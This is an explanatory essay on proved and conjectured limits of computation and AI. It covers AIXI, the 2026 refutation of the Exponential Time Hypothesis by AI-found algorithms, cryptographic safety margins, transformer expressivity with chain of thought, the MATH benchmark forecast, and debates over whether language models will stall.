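It is hard to find where the limit lies for practical data. In the scaling law *L* = *E* + *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ, the constant *E* is often taken to be the unpredictability of text that no method could remove. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated it at 1.69 in their units. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same kind of formula to data reconstructed from that paper and got 1.82. Both figures come from one family of models,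 and the real unpredictability of text may be lower than either.

The inequality also applies only to a given set of data. No analysis of star positions could have refuted Comte, but the spectroscope supplied a different kind of data. An AI system that can run experiments can get past the limits of its training data in the same way, but only as fast as its experiments allow.

### What no program can do

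Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, *H*. A programmer could use it to write a second program, *D*, which takes the text of any program, uses *H* to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If *D* receives its own text, it stops exactly when *H* predicts that it won't. So *H* is wrong about at least one case, whatever its design.

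In 1936 Turing and Alonzo Church also showed that no program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. A program can still be extremely useful without handling every case, and it can prove a great many statements, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In October OpenAI released *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, with its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

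Other theorems give the minimum amount of work for problems that programs can solve. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least log₂(1,000,000!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million. Standard methods need fewer than 20 million, so they are already close to this limit. But the limit applies only to methods that compare items. A program can sort a million dates without comparing any two of them by putting each one in a slot for its year, month and day. Similarly, theorems about what a particular kind of neural network can compute apply only to that kind.

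Some limits apply to every possible program. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that playing perfect chess on boards of any size requires time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. The theorem implies nothing about the standard 64-square board, and a chess program beat the world champion in 1997 without playing perfectly.

### The best possible agent

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind on how AI might develop beyond human level, place an upper bound on intelligence itself. They describe a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI", a theoretical ideal that Marcus Hutter, one of the report's authors, devised around 2000. Hutter called the ideal agent AIXI. With Shane Legg, another of the authors, he later proposed a score by which to rank any agent against it:

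score of agent π = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled to at most 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The agent scores high by doing well across a wide range of environments, especially simple ones.

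AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, so no agent can do better on this measure, whatever method its designers use. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have generated its experience so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average across these programs, taking into account everything it might later see and do.

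No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for an environment would require solving Turing's halting problem. Hutter also described a computable version, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and allows each *t* steps. It needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps for every action. With programs of only 1,000 bits, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰¹.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and consider a decade of such growth, which would multiply it by 10¹⁰. Using all of that compute to run Hutter's computable version would raise *l* by 33 bits, since 2³³ is about 10¹⁰. Nobody plans to build AI this way, but the result illustrates why the optimum helps so little in predicting dates. It doesn't show how close methods that use less compute can come to it, or how soon.

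The score has other limitations as an upper bound on practical ability. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a poor choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly by ordinary standards. The score is also an average over environments, so we could not tell from it whether an agent can run a factory. Some environments limit how well any agent can do. For example, AIXI could at best draw against a perfect noughts and crosses player. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues do not expect even an AI far beyond human level to be omnipotent in the real world.

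### A conjecture that stood in for a proof

For most practical problems, researchers have no proof of a useful lower bound and rely on conjectures. The best-studied case is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has *n* variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses with at most three parts each, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them.

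Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of such problems, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If 3-SAT is in P, so is every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

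In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to ETH, for some constant *c* greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*cn*). If ETH is true, better algorithms can lower the factor by which each extra variable multiplies the worst-case time, but only to some limit above 1.

The record of known methods seemed to support this. The best factor fell from 1.618 in 1985 to 1.334 in 1999 and about 1.307 by 2011. It was still about 1.307 in August 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), a page that tracks the record. In *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2020), Nikhil Vyas and Ryan Williams described similar reasoning for *k*-SAT, where clauses have up to *k* parts. They explained that all the known approaches (backtracking, local search and the polynomial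 method) reduce the exponent *n* by only about *n*/*k*, times a constant. For this reason, researchers had hypothesised that no algorithm, known or unknown, does fundamentally better.

Others tried to prove the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In 2025 a paper in *Frontiers of Computer Science* presented a proof that SAT requires essentially exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument relied on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. Williams had long doubted ETH in public, so not everyone in the field had mistaken it for a fact.

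### How the hypothesis fell

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes ETH, and Anthropic published another a few hours later. AI models had found both on 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Both companies had checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

The new algorithms count all the settings that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

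2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

where the O allows for a constant factor. Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So for any *c* above zero, however small, the algorithm eventually beats 2^(*cn*).

The ratio shrinks extremely slowly. Without the constant, and with logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, traces this to how the algorithm works. Anthropic's model converted the counting problem into a sum over a network of *K* nodes in which every pair shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of its strings. The algorithm must multiply the tables' entries for each combination and add up the products.

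Trying every combination takes time 2^*S*, where *S* is the total number of shared bits. The algorithm instead rewrites the tests that keep the shared strings equal as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. It merges groups of nodes within each term, then repeats the procedure on the smaller network. Each added level multiplies the exponent per bit by about 1/√2 but squares the number of nodes required, *K*. Squaring *K* doubles log *K*, so the exponent per bit falls in proportion to 1/√log *K*, which is why the running time contains a square root. Starting from two nodes, ten levels would cut the exponent per bit about 32-fold but require 2^1,024 nodes.

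As a result, neither algorithm is of any practical use. Majdoddin calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's version would overtake the best older methods. For counting solutions to formulas with one clause per variable, the threshold was about 2^33,858 clauses, which Majdoddin's improvements reduced to about 2^420. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT formulas in general, the improved threshold is 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

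Majdoddin also proved a lower bound for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and all the improved versions. Under his model of the computation required, none of them can give an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. This limit, too, covers only one class of methods. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's algorithm, which needs even more variables before it gives an advantage, or to another kind of construction that Majdoddin identifies.

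### What lost its support

Researchers had used ETH mainly to argue that other problems are hard. They would show that a fast algorithm for another problem would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, so if ETH holds, the other problem has no fast algorithm. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis, GeekWeek reports. The conditional theorems in those papers are still valid, but they no longer show that the other problems are hard.

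Some of the conclusions are now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that inherit a subexponential algorithm from 3-SAT, including Independent Set, the search for a large group of points in a network with no two linked. According to the paper, no such algorithm is known for several related problems in which the chosen points must all be connected to each other. The usual translation of these problems into 3-SAT needs about *n* log *n* variables, and the extra factor of log *n* cancels the gain. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the speed-up to an entire model of computation. If a machine that may guess solves a problem in *t* steps, an ordinary machine can solve it in time 2^O(*t* log log *t* / √log *t*).

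The new algorithms are subexponential for every fixed *k*, so they also refute a stronger conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). Under SETH, the advantage over exhaustive search on *k*-SAT shrinks to nothing as *k* grows. Researchers had derived from SETH that various everyday problems have no algorithm much faster than the standard one, and Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) mention such results in geometry, time-series analysis and economics. Many of these results rest on a conjecture about pairs of vectors that follows from SETH. The refutation of SETH removes a reason to believe that conjecture but does not show that it is false.

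Brunner and colleagues argue that much of the rest can be recovered using an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) from 1990. SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms do not refute it, because *n*/√log *n* eventually exceeds *n*^0.999 and every other power of *n* with an exponent below 1. The table gives three of their examples, and all entries refer to the exponent in the running time.

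| Problem | Too fast to be possible, under ETH | Too fast to be possible, under SH |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set with *n* points | anything of lower order than *n* | *n*^(1−ε) |
| A round trip through all *n* points of a flat network | anything of lower order than √*n* | *n*^(1/2−ε) |
| *k* × *k* Clique, choosing one point from each of *k* rows so that all are linked | anything of lower order than *k* log *k* | *k*^(1−ε) |

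The loss is tiny in the first two rows. The third has a real gap because SH cannot distinguish *k* log *k* from *k*, and one researcher has already proposed a separate hypothesis to restore the stronger bound. Brunner and colleagues also list fallbacks in case SH fails, which seems prudent after two refutations on one day, though each fallback is also a conjecture.

P versus NP remains open. The new running time is still far above any polynomial, and the refutation doesn't show whether a polynomial algorithm exists. In an AFP interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately, while Williams thought the result opened up the possibility of much more efficient computing.

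Conjectured limits sometimes become more secure. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) pointed readers to a talk by Dana Moshkovitz on a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Under this conjecture, made in 2002, even approximate answers to certain puzzles are as hard to find as exact answers to the hardest problems in NP. With a proof, this limit would depend only on P and NP being different.

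### Codes that depend on unproved limits

Cryptographers have to rely on conjectured limits because people need secure messages now. One proved alternative is to combine each message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that the encrypted text then contains no information about the message's content, so no future method can extract any. But the sender and receiver must first share a secret key as long as everything they will ever send, which is impractical for most purposes.

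Practical encryption systems use short keys and assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. RSA, for example, is secure only if nobody can quickly split a large number into its prime factors. When RSA's inventors published a 129-digit challenge number in 1977, Ronald Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method then known. Volunteers factored the challenge number in 1994 after eight months, using about 1,600 computers and a method invented in 1981.

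Designers therefore leave a margin for attacks that nobody has described. Lenstra and Verheul made this margin explicit in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They assumed that better hardware would halve the cost of an attack every 18 months, and that better factoring algorithms would halve it again in the same time, as they roughly had since the 1970s. Over 15 years, these twenty halvings would cut the cost by a factor of about a million. For 2020 they recommended RSA keys of 1,881 bits. By the end of that year, the largest RSA number that anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits.

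Such a margin protects against gradual progress, including progress from methods unknown when someone chose the key, but not against a method that makes the problem easy. Peter Shor found one for factoring in 1994, though it requires a large quantum computer. SIKE was a candidate for encryption that would resist quantum computers, and researchers had studied its underlying scheme for about a decade. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to break one version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer.

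On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They described no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of over several years.

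The two companies did not name the algorithms, publish their methods, or say how much the findings reduce the computation an attack needs. A thousandfold reduction would remove about 10 bits of security, which many systems could tolerate, while a polynomial-time attack would leave no key length safe for long. Outsiders cannot tell from the statement where the findings fall between these extremes. The statement also does not show that AI has broken internet encryption in general, or that the new standards are proved secure.

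The new standards depend on conjectures too, mostly about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Aaronson (2024) called it an extremely big deal if correct, but others found a bug, and Chen withdrew the claim after about a week. The standards survived because that attack failed, and failed attacks are the usual evidence of security in this field. OpenAI and Anthropic write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

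### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to prove a limit on all machine learning. They imagined an engineer who may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and can collect as many examples of human behaviour as the method has time to read. The engineer must find a program of limited length that, given a situation, behaves as a person might. The program only has to do better than chance by a non-negligible margin. They concluded that no efficient method can succeed.

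The proof works by reduction, like the ones that used ETH. Suppose an efficient learner existed. Take a source of question-and-answer pairs with a guarantee that either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. To find out which is true, we could run the learner on samples from the source and test the program it produces on new samples. If the program beats guessing, a perfect predictor exists, and otherwise none does. Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is as hard as any problem in NP. The learner would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for everything in NP, which most theorists believe impossible. So even if every step is right, the limit depends on a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

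In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objected to an assumption about the data. The reduction works only if the learner succeeds on every source of the specified kind, including the contrived ones that make Hirahara's problem hard. An engineer who wants human-like AI needs to succeed only on data from people. The proof does not show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the contrived sources.

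This objection seems to defeat the conclusion about AI, though the theorem about learning from arbitrary sources may still be true. Language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is good evidence that the data people produce have regularities that the hard cases lack. This does not strictly contradict the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become larger.

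Researchers met the same gap between the worst case and the useful case long before language models. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of just three simple units can fit a given set of examples is as hard as 3-SAT. Engineers now routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. They don't need a perfect fit to every possible set of examples, and they can change the network when training goes badly. Similarly, for *k*-SAT itself, Vyas and Williams gave an algorithm for randomly generated formulas that runs faster than is conjectured to be possible for the hardest ones.

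Guerzhoy describes two obstacles to repairing van Rooij and colleagues' proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that the corresponding data are hard to learn from. The second is that each learning system is biased towards some patterns over others. A system whose biases happen to suit human behaviour could learn it efficiently while failing on most other sources of data, so a repaired proof would have to show that no efficient system can have such biases.

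## What counts as a new method

A forecaster who argues from known methods needs a list of them, and two forecasters looking at the same field can write different lists. In lithography, the choice of list made little difference to whether a forecast counted as right, but in AI it often determines the answer.

The best-known language models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. The model writes a passage by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and running again.

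Someone who doubts that "current methods" will reach a goal may mean the architecture, the training procedure, the data, or the way people use the model. If they mean the architecture, every transformer counts as the old method. If they mean the training procedure, predicting the next token of existing text is one method, and rewarding a model for answers that pass a check is another. The data can matter too, because the same network trained in the same way on different text gains different abilities. As for use, people can ask a model for an immediate answer, ask it to show its working first, let it try many times, or connect it to a calculator or a proof checker.

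### The forecast for the MATH benchmark

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In one of the easier problems, the solver must work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven. Each problem has a single final answer, so a program can mark it. For a human comparison, six university students had an hour to try 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

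The language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and larger ones did only slightly better. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy would keep rising by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in parameters. On that trend a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The largest model they tested had 1.75 × 10¹¹.

One can reproduce the figure from their results for GPT-2, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as the model grew from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, or about 1.28 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 33.1 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases, which gives roughly 10³⁵ parameters.

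The exponent depends heavily on which data points and which curve are used. The two sizes of GPT-3 that were shown a few examples before answering scored 3.0% and 5.2%, and a straight line through those points reaches 40% at about 10²⁹ parameters. An S-shaped (logistic) curve suits a percentage better, and one drawn through the two GPT-2 points reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹. But nobody could have built a model of any of these sizes, so the practical conclusion was the same.

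Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from the trend that bigger versions of the transformers of the time would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future. They also concluded that the field would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community" to make much progress with practical resources.

### What changed in a year

In 2022 Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Google built it. They started from PaLM, a family of ordinary transformer language models, and continued its next-token training on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, keeping the formulas intact when they cleaned the web pages. Before each problem, they showed the model four others with worked solutions so that it would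 write out its own working.

They also had the model attempt each problem many times (64 for the largest version, 256 for the others) and took the most common final answer. Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers seldom agree. The table shows each contribution separately.

| Parameters | PaLM | With further training on mathematics | With that training and a vote |
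|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM column shows the effect of size alone. The 2021 trend line, extended to 540 billion parameters, gives about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough, because the GPT-2 models were trained on MATH problems and PaLM was not. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have been right that making the same kind of model bigger would barely help.

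But their estimate of 10³⁵ parameters did not predict when a model would reach 40%. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva passed 40% with about 10²⁴ times fewer parameters. After the further training, even the smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM on a single attempt.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva had memorised the answers. They took the 100 problems that the middle-sized model had solved with the strongest majorities among its sampled answers, searched for them in the mathematical web pages used for training, and found none. They also reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers, and the model did not do clearly better on the originals. They estimated that about 8% of the middle-sized model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning, too few to change the overall conclusion.

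Whether the field needed a new method depends on what counts as new. The table applies each definition to the claim that the methods of 2021 would not reach 40% with practical resources.

| Line drawn by | What Minerva changed | The claim about 2021 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | nothing important; PaLM and Minerva are transformers | wrong |
| Training procedure | nothing important; the task was still to predict the next token | wrong |
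| Data | billions of tokens of mathematics with formulas intact | survives |
| Manner of use | a vote over many attempts | survives, since the best score without a vote was 33.6% |

The argument about data is a weak defence of the claim, because training on much more mathematics was already a known method in 2021. For their paper that year, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a large set of practice exercises and trained the GPT-2 models on them. With this training, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as one 130 times larger without it.

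Voting has a better claim to be new. Lewkowycz and colleagues credit it to a 2022 paper, though researchers had already been drawing many samples from models that write code. The idea is very simple, and "algorithmic advancement" overstates it. For the largest model, training on extra mathematics, a known method, added 25 of the roughly 41 points gained. Voting added the other 17 and took the score past 40%.

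### An early test of a good idea

Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried having the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 write a full solution before answering. They expected this to help on hard problems, where a single pass through the network might not be enough, but the model's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one mistake led to errors in everything the model wrote after it.

The same technique can hurt a weak model and help a strong one. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time reaches the right answer only 6% of the time, and might do better by guessing from the look of the problem. At 95% per step it reaches the right answer 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time.

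GPT-2 was a weak model in this sense. Even when given the entire official solution except the final answer, a slightly smaller version gave the right answer only about 40% of the time. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show what written working could do, so its failure was weak evidence against the technique. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the technique could still raise accuracy once models stopped confusing themselves. A reader who considered only the result would have ruled out an idea that became one of the most productive of the next five years.

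Later, developers trained models specifically to produce useful working. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored about 95% on MATH. It had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Anyone who counts a change of training procedure as a new method would therefore credit a new method with the final gains on the benchmark.

School competitions no longer distinguish the best models, and attention has moved to unsolved problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes two announcements from 20 November 2026. The first was that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, than the one OpenAI released in September. The second was that Alpöge, working with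 Anthropic's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists have proved limits on transformers that hold for any choice of parameters, and so for any data and any training procedure. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results. Most compare a transformer to a circuit, which is a network of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output.

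A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of these gates can solve it at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than a fixed power of its length. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds.

A transformer works similarly. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer handles all the tokens in parallel. To prove the limit, theorists replace every operation in a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. The averages that attention takes over many tokens require MAJORITY gates. The whole circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed, so a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's arithmetic, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the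 input's length.

Following cups through a shuffle is probably outside this class. Suppose a text lists a thousand rearrangements of five cups in a row. A person would find the final order by working through the list one item at a time. Most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for lists of every length. If they are right, every transformer that answers immediately fails on some lists once they are long enough.

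This limit depends on a conjecture, just as the limit for 3-SAT depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Nobody has proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. But transformers whose arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, have a proved limit. They can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. AC⁰ circuits have no MAJORITY gates, and it has been proved that no family of them can tell whether more than half the entries are ones in lists of every length.

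A different architecture would not necessarily avoid the TC⁰ limit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), the source of one of the proofs, attributes the limit to parallel processing, which also makes it practical to train networks at very large scale. Any other design that people can train at that scale would probably have a similar limit.

### The same network with written steps

All of this applies to a model that answers immediately. When the model writes intermediate steps, each new token becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can build on the last one. In the largest Minerva, a calculation can pass through 118 layers in sequence if the model answers at once. If it first writes 512 tokens, the most that Lewkowycz and colleagues allowed, the sequence can be about 60,000 layers long. For the cups, the model can write down the current order after each rearrangement,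 so each step needs only the latest order and the next rearrangement.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for written steps.) The table gives their results, along with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, for an input of *n* tokens.

| Number of written steps | What transformers can solve |
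|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to *n* | tasks like the cups, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | anything that a computer can |

The proof reaches P by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it writes a token for every move, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way the head went. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the past movements to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. Attention can carry out these look-ups.

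*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for arithmetic with a fixed number of bits. A transformer that writes *T* steps can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on three tasks that seem to require working in sequence: combining rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. Fairly shallow networks succeeded when they wrote out steps, while networks that didn't had to be very deep or failed altogether.

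The claim that transformers cannot follow a long chain of reasoning therefore probably holds only for one particular way of using the architecture. The remaining limit is the amount of computation required. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

The positive theorems are limited too, because they show that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them. Some of the proofs also use an idealised form of attention. In 2021 GPT-2, a transformer, could write as many steps as anyone liked, but writing them made it perform worse. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating such results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge.

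### Will language models stop short of human level?

The largest dispute in the field also involves the question of where a method ends. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.

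The figure is hard to interpret because "scaling up current approaches" could mean only making the same models larger, or it could include everything developers now do to them. PaLM and Minerva show how much the answer can depend on which meaning is used. The figure is also old for this field, since the respondents had seen none of the results of 2026.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to large language models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun regards these models as a dead end. He objects to both their architecture and their data. A language model predicts tokens, and in his view most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than text. He wants "world models", which would ignore unpredictable detail and predict the consequences of actions more abstractly. According to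 IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, he told an audience in Seoul in October that language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not change LeCun's mind. When Elon Musk hailed it as a sign of superintelligence, LeCun replied on 22 November that AI still had not achieved "level-5" driving, in which a car can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes people who answered that driverless cars already carry passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

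LeCun's facts about learning speed are hard to dispute. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, reports that Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, which amounts to hundreds of human lifetimes of driving. These facts about what existing systems need support the claim that no known method learns to drive as quickly as a teenager, but they leave open whether language models or their descendants ever will.

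Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling in a November 2025 interview and said that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises his reasons. More data, parameters and computing power would still bring progress, but were unlikely to bring another leap like those of the past decade. The basic problem was that models generalise far worse than people do. The training procedure could be at fault, and a transformer trained in some other way might not have this problem.

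In 2024, François Chollet, who designed the ARC visual puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved about 5% of the puzzles. That December, another OpenAI model, o3, scored 76% within the test's spending limit and 88% with far more computing. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and a qualitative change from earlier language models. He counted o3 as a new method because of how it arrives at its answers. Someone who classifies methods by architecture would count it as another language model and conclude that it refuted his pessimism.

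### The Riemann proof as evidence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since at least 2022 that scaling will not solve the core problems of AI. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, an observed regularity that eventually ran out. It also reports that Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods backed by computing power work best in the long run, now shares Marcus's doubts about language models.

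Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have found the proof without an exceptional mathematician guiding the work for several months. The proof also relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields have anything similar. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov led to little outside chess.

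Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same feature. He thinks the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The two agree that checkable answers matter, but disagree about how much other valuable work is checkable and whether skill gained on checkable problems carries over to the rest. *Understanding AI* leaves both possibilities open, including that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

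The Deep Blue comparison seems too strong, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and prose. Marcus's point about Lean is stronger. He has long favoured hybrid systems, which join neural networks to symbolic programs, and a language model working with a proof checker fits that description. Nobody disputes what happened, but someone else could describe it as a language model using a tool and count the proof as a success for language models rather than hybrids.

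The forecast that language models will stall cannot be refuted if every addition to a language model makes it a different method, and neither can the forecast that scaling will suffice if anything containing a language model counts as scaling. A forecaster can avoid both problems by defining the method beforehand, for example by predicting that no transformer trained only on next-token prediction and working without tools will pass a certain test by 2030.

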